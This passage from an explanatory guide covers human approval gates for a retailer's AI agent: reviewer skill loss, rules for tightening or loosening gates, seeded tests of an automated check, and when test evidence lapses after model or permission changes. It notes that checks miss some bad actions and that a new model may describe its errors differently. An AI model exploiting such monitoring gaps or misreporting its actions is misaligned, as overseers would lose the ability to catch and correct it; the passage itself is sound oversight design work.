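Removing gates also means that the reviewer sees fewer routine actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that someone who sees only rare anomalies may lose familiarity with how the system normally behaves. The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial process control and is applied to agents by analogy, not on the basis of measurements. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people to maintain their skills. Each day, the retailer could send its reviewer 2 of the 68 class C actions that the automated check allows. On the earlier figures, the check misses only one bad action in 25 days,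 so she would almost never find an error among them. The retailer would still need seeded tests to measure how often the check misses bad actions.

Tightening a gate should require much less evidence than loosening it, because a week of unnecessary approvals does little harm compared with another wrong email to the whole mailing list. One approved action that causes serious harm, or one refusal that doesn't take effect, is enough reason to tighten it. Any employee on duty should be able to tighten a gate, but loosening it should require approval from the owner of the consequence classes and a second person whose targets don't depend on speed. Suspending the tool or lowering its limit is often a safer way to tighten a gate than adding requests, which could tire the reviewer and lower detection elsewhere, as in Turan's simulation.

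Test results also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void earlier evidence, changes that need a partial retest and changes that have no effect. In their scheme, a model change that could alter tested behaviour normally voids the evidence, as does adding a more consequential type of action or removing a critical control. The retailer could apply this as follows.

| Change | Earlier results | What to repeat |
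|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void, because the agent may make different errors and describe them differently | The trial on past cases, with requests from the new agent, then seeded tests |
| New tool, wider permission or higher limit | Void for that tool | Scoring, dummy refusals and seeded errors for the tool |
| New automated check or threshold | Partly valid | Tests that enter before the check |
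| New request screen | Partly valid | The same past cases on the old and new screens |
| New reviewer, or many more requests | Partly valid | Review times and seeded tests |
| New colours in a manager's report | Valid | Nothing |

The retailer can apply these rules only if it knows when something has changed. It should fix the model version in its contract or settings if the supplier allows it. It should also have the software compare the agent's tools and permissions with the tested list every day.

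Hsu and colleagues also give evidence an expiry date. In their two worked examples, the evidence is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. At one seeded test a day, the retailer couldn't complete 30 tests in that time. If its supplier replaces the model every few weeks, the retailer will never collect enough seeded results for any one version. It will have to rely mainly on the trial on past cases, which it can repeat in a few days if several reviewers share the work.
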